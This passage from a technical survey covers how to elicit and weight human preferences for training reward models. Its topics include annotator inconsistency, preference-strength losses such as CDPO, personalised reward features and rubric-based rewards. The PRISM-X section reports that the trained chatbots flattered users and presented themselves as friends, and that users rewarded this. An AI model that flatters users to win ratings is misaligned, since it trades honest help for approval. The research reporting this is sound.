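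To test the effect of wording, the paper uses three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that make the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same while suppressing automatic shutdown.

Rewording a question can change individual answers without changing the average. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22 per cent of annotators changed their score by more than 30 points, yet the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. With the reactor prompts, 24 per cent changed their score by that much, but the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Averaging over many people removes the variation in individual answers but not a shift in the average. One researcher decided which prompts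 were equivalent, and the reactor prompts may differ in meaning. The first asks to "rapidly increase reactivity", which sounds like sabotage, and the second to "maximize reactor power output", which could come from a reckless operator.

### Removing noise or removing people

The obvious remedy is to drop the annotators who contradict themselves most. To find them in PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

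inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most people's average ratio was below 1.

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out high-inconsistency annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and shifts average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. The detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half of that, or 6.6 points. The verdicts come from simulated panels of five people. Panels drawn only from the consistent half reversed 17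 of the 150 verdicts (11.3 per cent), and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half reversed 11. The 18.6 per cent appears to be the sum of the two.

Even the smaller effects would matter for a chatbot. The inconsistent annotators were more permissive, so a reward model trained without them would probably favour more refusals. That would be an improvement only if their permissiveness was noise rather than their actual view.

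Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators do not form an identifiable group. Age, education, politics, religion and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, and there was no separate cluster of bad annotators. Filtering by inconsistency should therefore not exclude any one demographic group. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that traits such as education and experience of toxic content help explain how harmful people consider a prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues still warn that filtering may discard valid answers, prefer a review before anyone is excluded, and leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

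This answer is incomplete, because people can share a point of view without sharing an age or a religion. The ratio also penalises some careful annotators. Suppose a theme contains three dangerous prompts and two harmless ones. Someone scores them 90, 90, 90, 10 and 10, and splits their other ratings evenly between 90 and 10. They get a ratio of about 1.2, which is worse than random, without contradicting themselves. Someone who scores all five at 90 gets a ratio of 0. The second person looks more consistent and also gives higher harm ratings, so consistency and strictness could be linked even if nobody answered carelessly.

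The paper's statistics are another reason not to start by removing people. In its model of the inconsistency ratio, differences between themes account for about half of the variance, and differences between annotators for about 11 per cent. A developer would usually do better to rewrite or drop the questions that produce erratic answers, and to remove people only for failing tests that have a clear right answer.

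### Preferences that change over time

People may also contradict an earlier answer because they have changed their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by repeatedly asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years of life gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

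When people faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. People with stable preferences could show such rates through ordinary randomness in their choices.

Better evidence of real change comes from models fitted to each person's answers in each session. The longer the time between two sessions, the less the models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models trained on individual answers also had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the most stable group. In three of four tests, the errors for the least stable people grew with the number of questions since training. Constant noise would not cause that growth, but increasing fatigue could.

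The same ambiguity affects people who became more consistent. Nearly half of the participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. The developer should trust their earlier answers if they were tired and taking shortcuts, but their later answers if they were working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

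Suppose Ana's weight on an error is 20 in March and 8 in April. If she explains that she has since seen how often refusals leave patients without help, the developer has good reason to use 8. If she is surprised by the difference and can't explain it, the developer should treat her weight as somewhere between 8 and 20. That range includes the threshold of 10, so it doesn't settle whether she would choose P or Q.

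### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

A developer can also change how people answer so that their choices fit the reward model's assumptions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple driving game. The vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values, then compared short stretches of driving.

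People could sensibly compare two paths in at least two ways. One is by partial return, the total points scored within the stretch shown, which most RLHF methods assume people use. Another is by regret, the number of points by which a path's moves fall short of the best available. Suppose both paths take three moves from the same place. Path A collects two coins but ends six moves from the destination, and path B collects nothing but ends two moves away. A has the higher partial return, at −3 + 2 = −1 compared with −3 for B. If the vehicle then drives straight to the destination, A finishes with −1 − 6 + 50 = 43 points and B with −3 − 2 + 50 = 45. If 45 is the best possible total, A has a regret of 2 and B has a regret of 0, so B is better by that measure. An algorithm that assumes one rule when people follow the other will draw wrong conclusions about what they value.

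The researchers tried to move people towards each rule and compared their choices with those of a control group:

| What changed | People per group | Fit to partial return | Fit to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen showed each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Better | Better |
| Participants learned to calculate it | 10 | Better | Better |
| Participants learned to calculate it, then judged a different game | 10 | Better | No clear change |
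| The question had different wording | 9 | Slightly better | No significant change |

The control group in the last experiment was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The question meant to encourage partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one meant to encourage regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third rule instead moved people significantly towards regret. With nine or ten people per group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a developer cannot assume that a new wording will work as intended.

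A better fit did not always produce a better reward model either. People who learned to judge by partial return followed that rule more closely than the control group, but the rewards learned from their choices led to good driving less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return itself, which can leave the true rewards undetermined no matter how closely people follow it.

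They describe their methods as changing how people express their values without changing the values themselves. That is plausible in the game, where the points were fixed and everyone had learned them. A health assistant has no such list of points. Telling Ana to consider what happens after the user reads an answer would clarify what she is judging, and she could still give an error any weight. Telling her that one error is as bad as ten refusals would replace her weight with the developer's. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest an instruction between these extremes, "prioritize accuracy over fluency", to make ratings more consistent. It would probably work, but the ratings would partly measure how well people follow instructions.

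One way to detect steering would be to teach two randomly assigned groups different rules, fit each group's answers with the model that matches its rule, and compare the weights on errors and refusals. If the training changed only how people expressed their values, the weights should be about the same. If they differ, either the training changed what people said they valued or one of the models is wrong.

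### A checklist

The numerical limits in this table come from Ghafouri and colleagues, who offer them as starting points.

| Check | How to do it | Pass mark | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Repeat 5–8% of items, and at least 15–20 per person, with 20 or more other items in between | Scores within 15 points out of 100, or within 1 point on a five-point scale. For choices, agreement well above 50% | No preference, or options that are nearly equal |
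| Reworded items | Write a second version of 10–15% of items without changing the meaning | Scores within 15 points out of 100. More than 30 is a clear failure | A preference that depends on wording |
| Swapped order | Show the same two options in the opposite order | The same choice. No set rate for a whole survey | A habit of picking the first or last option |
| Dominated options | Include an option that is worse in every respect, such as more errors and more refusals | The person rejects it. For ratings, scoring it better by more than 15 points is a failure | Inattention or a misunderstanding |
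| A second method | Estimate the same weight from choices and from stated amounts | No set figure. Both weights should lead to the same decision | A weight that belongs to the method |

To adapt the limits to a particular task, the developer can first repeat some items with an obvious answer and see how much attentive people's scores vary. The paper suggests setting the limit 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference.

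Repeats are cheap, adding 250 dollars to a budget of 5,000 in the paper's example. But 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency. Someone who would agree with themselves 80 per cent of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent on 20 items. The estimate is good enough to find people who answer at random, but not to rank the others.

The pass mark for repeated choices must also depend on how close the options are in value to the respondent. If Ana picks 1 fewer error over 15 fewer refusals 73 per cent of the time, two of her answers to that question will match only 61 per cent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), even though her weight has not changed. If the alternative is 2 fewer refusals, her answers should almost always match. Repeating both kinds of question shows whether she is inconsistent mainly near her indifference point, where it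 is harmless, or throughout the survey.

If many people fail on the same item, the developer should rewrite it. If one person fails on many items, including ones with a dominated option, the developer should review that person's answers and perhaps exclude them. Someone who consistently understands "serious error" differently from everyone else, or who has learned to give the developer's preferred answer, will still pass every check in the table.

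## Training a reward model on the elicited weights

The reward model has to reflect how much people care about different improvements. One approach includes the strength of each preference in the training loss, so that more important improvements get larger gaps in score. Another scores several features of an answer separately and combines the scores using weights that can differ from person to person.

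### Matching score gaps to payments

Whitfill and Slocum replace the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error. If a labeller would pay w to get answer A instead of the worse answer B, the loss for that pair is

loss = (r(A) − r(B) − w)²

The squared error is zero when the gap in reward equals the payment, w. Suppose Ana would pay 2 dollars to turn a dangerous dose into a safe one, and 10 cents to turn a needless refusal into a helpful answer. A half-trained reward model gives both improvements a gap of 1. The slope of the squared error, 2 × (gap − w), is the rate at which the loss changes as the gap widens.

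| Improvement | Payment | Squared error | Slope | Bradley–Terry loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dose | 2.00 | (1 − 2)² = 1 | −2 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| Answer instead of refusal | 0.10 | (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 | +1.8 | 0.31 | −0.27 |

Training moves each gap in the direction that lowers the loss. Squared error widens the gap for the dose to 2 and narrows the gap for the refusal to 0.10, a ratio of 20. Bradley–Terry widens both gaps equally, because its data record only that Ana picked the better answer each time.

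Whitfill and Slocum prove that this loss avoids the impossibility result for data that records only winners. Given payments for every pair of responses, training with it always produces the model the person most prefers among those the developer can build. The proof requires the payments to be accurate. If they are noisy, minimizing the squared error fits their average, so a few extreme figures can have a large effect. If Ana offers 2 dollars nine times and once types 20 by mistake, the fitted gap is 3.8 dollars.

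The same idea works for direct preference optimization (DPO). Write π(A) for the probability that the system gives answer A, and π₀(A) for that probability before training. The loss becomes

loss = (β × log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β × log(π(B) / π₀(B)) − w)²

where β controls how closely the system has to stay to its earlier behaviour. Whitfill and Slocum call this method cardinal direct preference optimization, or CDPO. The loss is zero when training has multiplied the odds of A over B by exp(w / β). With β at 0.1, Ana's 10 cents multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and her 2 dollars multiplies them by about 485 million. That figure is less extreme than it looks, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (words or parts of words). In an answer of 200 tokens, making each token about 10 per cent more likely would be enough.

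Recording the same payments in cents would make w a hundred times larger, and the system would have to change far more unless the developer also raised β. Whitfill and Slocum therefore rescaled the payments to have the same spread as Bradley–Terry gaps.

### Adding strength labels to Bradley–Terry

A developer can also keep the Bradley–Terry loss and add a label for the strength of each preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of training on such labels. Annotators marked the better of two responses as slightly better (m = 1), better (m = 2) or much better (m = 3). The table shows how strongly each loss widens a reward gap of 1 between the two responses, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). For comparison, the last row treats the label as a payment.

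| Loss | Formula | Force when "slightly better" | Force when "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | −log σ(gap) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | −log σ(gap − m) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Scaled | −m × log σ(gap) | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Squared error | (gap − m)² | 0 | 4 |

Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which treats a "much better" label like three copies of a "slightly better" one. This gives pairs with stronger labels priority when the model cannot fit every pair, but it does not set a larger target gap in reward for them. If 73 of 100 people call A much better and 27 call B much better, the loss is lowest when A's reward is about 1 higher than B's, just as it would be if people had said only which response was better.

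The labels can also reverse the result. If 60 people find A slightly better and 40 find B much better, the scaled loss gives A a total weight of 60 and B a total weight of 120, so B gets the higher score. That is reasonable only if "much better" means the same thing to everyone. The loss also assumes that "much better" is worth exactly three times as much as "slightly better". No combination of these labels on two pairs could express Ana's ratio of 20.

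Wang and colleagues trained the reward models on top of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better response a higher score, the models trained with the regular and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. The scaled-loss model scored 3.2 points higher than the regular-loss model on difficult chat questions and 2.7 points higher on safety, but 1.9 points lower on reasoning. When they started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7 with the regular loss, 93.0 with the margin loss and 93.7 with the scaled loss.

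The differences nearly disappeared when they trained chatbots with the corresponding versions of DPO. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges responses to difficult prompts, the regular, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, below the starting model's 55.7. The margins of error for the three versions were about 3 points. Strength labels helped the reward model somewhat, but there is little evidence here that they improved the chatbot.

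The dataset may also understate how much strength matters, because the researchers removed many disputed pairs. They dropped 10 per cent of pairs because the labels were widely spread, and excluded the 22 per cent whose average label rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In some of the removed pairs, one answer was probably better in one respect and worse in another, and such pairs are the most informative about how people weigh the two.

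### How much payments improved training

Whitfill and Slocum's dataset, CardinalPrefs, consists of the judgements described earlier, more than 25,000 from five labellers. The labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, earned about 15 dollars an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another. For some pairs, they valued an improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, instead of giving a payment.

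To check the data, Whitfill and Slocum predicted the payments for pairs they had held back from training. The squared error was 56 per cent lower after training on payments than after training on winners. This suggests that the payments contain information that the winners do not, but some of the reduction could come from matching the average size of the gaps, which only the payment loss trains the model to do. They also take the fact that the payments do not follow a logistic distribution as evidence against Bradley–Terry. That does not follow, because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two answers and makes no assumption about how the gaps vary from one pair to another.

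#### Choosing between two models

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model was better overall. The labellers also picked the better response to each prompt and stated a payment for it. Whitfill and Slocum then checked which model each training method would favour. Across 401 trials, CDPO favoured the labeller's preferred model 90.3 per cent of the time, and DPO 83.3 per cent.

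The two methods favoured different models in only 48 trials. CDPO was right in 44 of them and DPO in 16. The counts add up to more than 48 because both methods counted as right when the labeller found the models equally good, which seems to have happened 12 times. That leaves 32 trials in which only CDPO was right and 4 in which only DPO was.

This is good evidence that a person's payments predict their overall choice better than counting wins does. It is weaker evidence of how much better, because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded one that gave promising results. Each labeller also provided both the payments and the overall choice, so some labellers may have added up their own figures before choosing.

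#### Training chatbots

Whitfill and Slocum next trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on simulated preferences, using a reward model to supply the exact value of each response. CDPO's average reward was 50 per cent higher than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The advantage came from pairs of responses with medium and large differences in value. People cannot state their preferences that precisely, so the simulation shows how much data on preference strength could help under ideal conditions.

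Training on the real labels gave smaller differences. The first five rows of the table show how often the trained system's implied reward was higher for the labeller's preferred response, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Measure | Winners only (DPO) | Payments (CDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
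| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did not get more pairs right than the other system, but it did better on the pairs people would pay more for and worse on style. Training on the payments should produce this trade-off if labellers pay little for style. However, both systems were close to guessing on most measures, and the table gives no margins of error. Weighting pairs by payment also favours CDPO, because it trains on those weights. Claude's importance ratings are a more independent check, and both systems scored below 50 per cent on that measure.

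The results also depended heavily on β. With β at 0.01, accuracy weighted by payment was 75.6 per cent for CDPO and 47.2 per cent for DPO. With β at 0.25, it was 28.2 per cent for CDPO and 22.8 per cent for DPO. CDPO scored higher each time, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

#### Whose payments these are

The payments are hypothetical and come from only five people, too few to represent a chatbot's users. Whitfill and Slocum avoid having to represent users by aiming for the developer's preferences instead. The labellers then have to stand in for the developer, but they agreed with one another only about 67 per cent of the time on a small shared set.

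Each training pair had a payment from only one labeller, so the weights the reward model learns can depend on who labels which pairs. Ana would pay 2 dollars for a safe dose, Ben would pay 40 cents, and both would pay 10 cents to avoid a refusal. If Ana labels the questions about doses and Ben labels the refusals, the reward model learns to weight a safe dose 20 times as heavily as avoiding a refusal. If they swap, it learns to weight it 4 times as heavily.

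### Inferring strength from time and agreement

Kaufmann and colleagues' *ResponseRank* uses an indirect signal of preference strength, such as how quickly someone chose, instead of asking labellers to state it. It relies only on the order of that signal within groups of similar comparisons. Two seconds may be slow for Ana but fast for Ben, so the method ranks Ana's choices against her other choices. It can also rank comparisons of long responses separately from comparisons of short ones.

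Suppose Ana rejects a wrong dose in 1.2 seconds and chooses between two polite phrasings in 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank takes the faster choice to be the stronger preference. If s₁ is the reward gap for the dose and s₂ the gap for the phrasing, the loss is

loss = −log[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] − log[exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)]

The first term favours a larger gap for the dose than for the phrasing. The 1s come from an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always ranks last and so pushes the real gaps above zero. With s₁ = 1.7 and s₂ = 0.5 the loss is 0.87, and with the gaps swapped it is 1.76. Bradley–Terry gives 0.64 in both cases, because its loss doesn't depend on which preference was stronger. When a group contains a single comparison, ResponseRank's loss is the same as Bradley–Terry's, so a developer can mix pairs with and without a strength signal.

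A ranking of a few improvements may not determine the weights, since Ana and Ben would both rank fixing a serious error above fixing one refusal even if their weights differ. Narrowing down the size of each gap requires ranking many improvements of different sizes.

Kaufmann and colleagues simulated annotators who worked at different speeds. ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's performance with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. A method that used a fixed formula to convert response times into gaps did worse than Bradley–Terry because it ignored the differences in speed between annotators.

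On real chatbot comparisons from 227 crowdworkers, agreement between annotators was a useful signal but response time was not. The annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which probably obscured how long they spent choosing. Using agreement as the signal, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2 with about 30 per cent fewer pairs.

Some of the benefit may be unrelated to strength. Even random rankings beat the main Bradley–Terry model on the dataset's own test set, apparently because the ranking loss reduces overfitting, but they did not help on RewardBench 2. Like choice frequencies, agreement also cannot distinguish a spelling mistake from dangerous advice if everyone rejects both.

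Kaufmann and colleagues also trained three simulated robots and a simulated driver, using exact differences in reward as the signal. ResponseRank generally led to better behaviour, but with five runs per setting, the differences were often within the margin of error.

### Scoring features separately

If a developer has already elicited Ana's weight of 20, the simplest way to use it is to write it into the reward:

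reward = −20 × (chance of a serious error) − 1 × (1 if the assistant refuses, otherwise 0)

One model estimates the chance that an answer contains a serious error, and another detects refusals. With Ana's weight of 20, an answer with a 3 per cent chance of a serious error scores −0.6 and a refusal scores −1, so the assistant should answer. If the chance is 8 per cent, answering scores −1.6 and the assistant should refuse. With Ben's weight of 4, answering at 8 per cent scores −0.32, so the assistant should answer. The formula reproduces the standard gamble's thresholds of 5 per cent for Ana and 25 per cent for Ben.

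This makes the trade-off easy to inspect and change, but the weight's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the estimates it multiplies. If the error model estimates a 2 per cent chance of error when the true chance is 8 per cent, the assistant will answer questions that Ana would want it to decline. Training can make this worse by steering the assistant towards answers whose errors the error model misses.

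### Learning the features from many people

Often nobody has a complete list of the features that matter. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn the features from comparisons instead. Their reward for person h is

r(answer, h) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + w_d × feature_d

A neural network computes features that are the same for everyone, and each person has their own weights on them. Training adjusts the network and the raters' weights together to fit the raters' choices. The only extra information this needs is an anonymous label showing which choices came from the same person.

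To adapt the model to someone new, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights by logistic regression, as in the analysis of a choice experiment. Suppose the features happened to be errors avoided and refusals avoided, and Ana's weights on them were 4 and 0.2. Her score for version P over version Q would be 4 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, which gives a predicted probability of 88 per cent that she chooses P. Ben's weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give a score of −1.2 and a probability of 23 per cent.

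#### How many people to ask

Barreto and colleagues also analyse how the error in such a model depends on the number of raters, m, and the number of comparisons from each, n. The main part of their upper limit on the error is proportional to

√[(variation within a person / n + variation between people) / m]

Asking the same people more questions reduces only the first kind of variation. If the two kinds are equal, 1,000 comparisons from ten people give a limit about seven times as high as 1,000 comparisons from 1,000 people. For a fixed number of comparisons, the limit is lowest with one per person. In practice a developer would want several from each person, because they could infer very little about that person's weights from a single choice.

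#### Tests on simulated users

The researchers tested the method on 500 simulated users who had not contributed to the training data. They defined 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each one. The model did not receive these properties and had to learn its own features, usually 32. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model predicted about 70 per cent of that user's other choices. Performance was good by 30 comparisons, and further comparisons improved it only slightly.

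Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model did no better than leaving the model unchanged. This suggests a model trained on pooled choices loses the features on which people disagree. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when given ten of the user's choices, predicted no better than guessing, although these are 2024 models and current ones may do better.

Every weight for the simulated users was either 1 or −1, so the users differed in what they liked but not in how much they cared. The experiment therefore shows that the model can detect opposite tastes, but not that ten comparisons are enough to distinguish Ana from Ben, who both dislike errors and refusals but weigh them differently.

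The learned weights are also harder to interpret than Ana's 20. The features have no names, and doubling a feature while halving its weight leaves every score unchanged. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-written features for agreed-upon qualities such as safety, which would give at least those weights a clear meaning.

#### A test with the people themselves

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on 530 people who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier for the PRISM dataset. For each person, they had fitted weights on shared components that steer the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model. Participants talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which.

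| Chatbot | Chosen as best first response | Rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Stated weekly payment compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal weights | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Generic, with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the gain came from training on a diverse group's ratings. Personal weights added only 1.5 points to the average rating. They also added 10 cents a week to the payments, which were again hypothetical, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One reason for the small difference may be that people ask about different things, so a chatbot trained on everyone's ratings can partly adapt to a user from the question alone.

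The trained chatbots also wrote longer responses, flattered users more, and presented themselves as friends more often. Participants rewarded all three behaviors. Someone who rates such responses highly after a short conversation might not want a chatbot to behave this way every day, and weights fitted to those ratings would not discourage it.

### Setting weights with a rubric

Instead of inferring weights from choices, an expert can assign them directly as points in a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such a list into a reward:

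reward = (total weight of the criteria the answer meets) / (total weight of all criteria)

A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion. In one of their examples, a user asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The rubric has seven criteria, and the labels on them have the following weights in training:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
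| Uses the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends a safe dose | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why to correct only part of the problem at first | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids neglecting the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

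The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose scores 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81. An answer that recommends the safe dose but leaves out the calculation steps and the base deficit also scores 0.81, though few doctors would consider the two answers equally good.

Points like these are swing weights, so an expert can check them by judging whether two answers with the same score are equally good. Nobody had done that check here. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers chose a number for each label.

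#### Does it matter who sets the points?

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 34.8 per cent when trained on physicians' rubrics, 35.9 per cent when trained on rubrics that a language model wrote with a reference answer, and 32.0 per cent when trained on rubrics it wrote without one. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent.

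*RUBAS* (2026), which uses rubrics to train AI agents to act safely, also found little effect from changing the weights. It compared weights that a language model chose for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. The fixed set was 0.1 to 3.0 points better on safety, and usefulness changed by at most 1 point.

Despite these results, weights still matter when one answer is better on one criterion and worse on another. If good answers tend to meet most criteria and bad ones few, almost any set of weights ranks them the same way. Gunjal and colleagues' largest weight was also only about three times their smallest, so removing the labels tested a much smaller difference in weights than the one between Ana and Ben.

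Developers can also fit a rubric's weights to data. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on coding agents, warns that weights assigned by a language model can overemphasise secondary behaviours. Its method keeps the criteria but searches for weights that rank past attempts in the same order as their results. This suits coding, where tests can show whether an attempt succeeded. No such test can show how many refusals by a health assistant are as bad as one error, so its developer would have to fit the weights to people's judgements.

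#### Why dividing by the total causes problems

Gunjal and colleagues divide by the total weight to put every prompt's reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and make rewards comparable between prompts. But this also multiplies the rewards on different prompts by different numbers, which can change which model a developer should choose, according to the theorem about rewards described earlier. For example, missing the safe dose lowers the reward by 1 / 5.3 = 0.19, but if the rubric for a harmless question about film titles has only one criterion, missing it lowers the reward by 1.0, even if that criterion is labeled "Optional".

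*RAR^2* (2026) gives a version of the formula with negative weights, which count against an answer but are left out of the total. A developer can use them to make one serious error cancel all the points an answer earns elsewhere. If the good features are worth 22 points, an error worth −22 reduces an otherwise perfect answer's score to 0. This sets the trade-off within a prompt, but the reward still depends on how many points that prompt's rubric contains.

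The training algorithm can cause the same problem after the reward model has scored the answers. Gunjal and colleagues use GRPO, which in its standard form divides the rewards for each prompt's answers by their standard deviation. A reward model trained on payments might correctly penalize a dosing error on one prompt 20 times as much as a needless refusal on another, and GRPO would then remove most of that difference. To keep the difference, a developer has to turn off this rescaling or use the same divisor for every prompt.

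### Checking which weights the model learned

Whichever method a developer uses, they can test the trained reward model on pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. Suppose correcting a serious error raises the score by 3 on average, and replacing a needless refusal with an answer raises it by 0.5. The model then weights a serious error 6 times as heavily as a needless refusal. If the developer was aiming for Ana's weight of 20, this is too low. The assistant will answer when the chance of a serious error is as high as 17 per cent, although Ana would want it to decline above 5 per cent.

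Tests like RewardBench would miss this mistake, because either weight puts the better answer first in every such pair. Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation, which compares the sizes of the learned gaps with the sizes of the true ones. A score of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

A reward model can have the wrong exchange rate even when its reward gaps correlate highly with a person's values. Suppose Ana values three improvements on separate prompts at 1, 10 and 20, and the model gives them reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is above 0.999, but the model treats the largest improvement as only 3 times as important as the smallest, instead of 20 times. A developer who needs the exchange rate has to compare the ratios directly.

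## Whether weights from different people can be compared

Ana's weight on a serious error is 20 and Ben's is 4. Each weight is relative to how much that person minds a refusal, so the difference doesn't show that Ana minds errors five times as much as Ben does. They would also have these weights if they minded errors equally and Ben minded refusals five times as much as Ana does.

Measurement problems can make two people's weights differ, for example when one of them answers more carelessly, uses a rating scale differently or understands a word differently. Even with perfect measurement, someone would still have to decide whether a 10-point loss on Ana's scale is as large as a 10-point loss on Ben's.

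### Careless choices and weak preferences

Suppose a third person, Cal, answers the same choice survey as Ana and Ben. A logit model gives these coefficients:

| | Per serious error | Per needless refusal | Weight on an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −4.0 | −0.2 | 20 |
| Cal | −2.0 | −0.1 | 20 |
| Ben | −0.8 | −0.2 | 4 |

Cal's coefficients are half the size of Ana's. Perhaps he cares half as much about everything, or perhaps he cares as much as she does but chooses twice as erratically. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, explain why his choices can't settle this. With two options, their logit formula is the same as before except for an added scale, α:

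Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (V(A) − V(B))))

V is the value of an option under the person's true weights, and α is higher for people who choose more consistently. Because α multiplies every weight, Cal's choice probabilities would be the same with α = 1 and weights of −2.0 and −0.1 as with α = 0.5 and weights of −4.0 and −0.2. Analysts usually set α to 1 by convention, whatever the person's actual consistency.

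This does not affect the ratio of the coefficients, but it does affect their sizes, which matter when a developer adds up people's fitted scores. Suppose the developer is choosing between version P, which avoids 1 error, and version Q, which avoids 10 refusals. Ben's coefficients put Q ahead by 1.2 and Cal's put P ahead by 1.0, so Q wins by 0.2. If Cal had chosen as consistently as Ana, his coefficients would have put P ahead by 2.0, and P would have won by 0.8. If Cal was less consistent only because he was tired, then his tiredness changed which version won.

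Differences in consistency can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. Analysts who fit a mixed logit model often assume for simplicity that each coefficient varies independently across the population. Given people like Ana and Cal, such a model would allow for someone with coefficients of −4.0 and −0.1, whose weight is 40, and someone with −2.0 and −0.2, whose weight is 10, even though everyone's weight is 20. Letting the coefficients vary together fixes this, because a more consistent person's coefficients are all larger by the same factor.

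Some newer models include a separate random term for consistency, and researchers have used them to estimate how much of the variation between people is noise. Hess and Rose disagree with this interpretation, arguing that the extra term improves the model's fit by allowing more flexible distributions of the coefficients but does not separate noise from strength of preference. Separating them requires information from outside the choices, such as a measure of how attentive each person was, and an assumption about how that information relates to noise. For example, a developer could assume that tiredness affects how consistently Cal chooses but not what he values.

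### The Swait–Louviere test

Researchers face the same problem when they compare groups, such as doctors and patients. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test of whether two groups could have the same weights and differ only in noise. If only the noise differs, one group's coefficients are all the same multiple of the other's. Cal's coefficients are all 0.5 times Ana's. But Ben's coefficient for errors is 0.2 times Ana's and his coefficient for refusals equals hers, so no single multiple fits.

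*Discrete choice models* (Davis, Burton and Kragt, 2016) sets out a version of the procedure that uses the log-likelihood. This is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the choices people made. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

1. Fit a separate model to each group and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit one model to both groups, with shared coefficients that one group may multiply by a single number. Double the drop in log-likelihood. If the result is above a standard statistical threshold, the groups have different weights.
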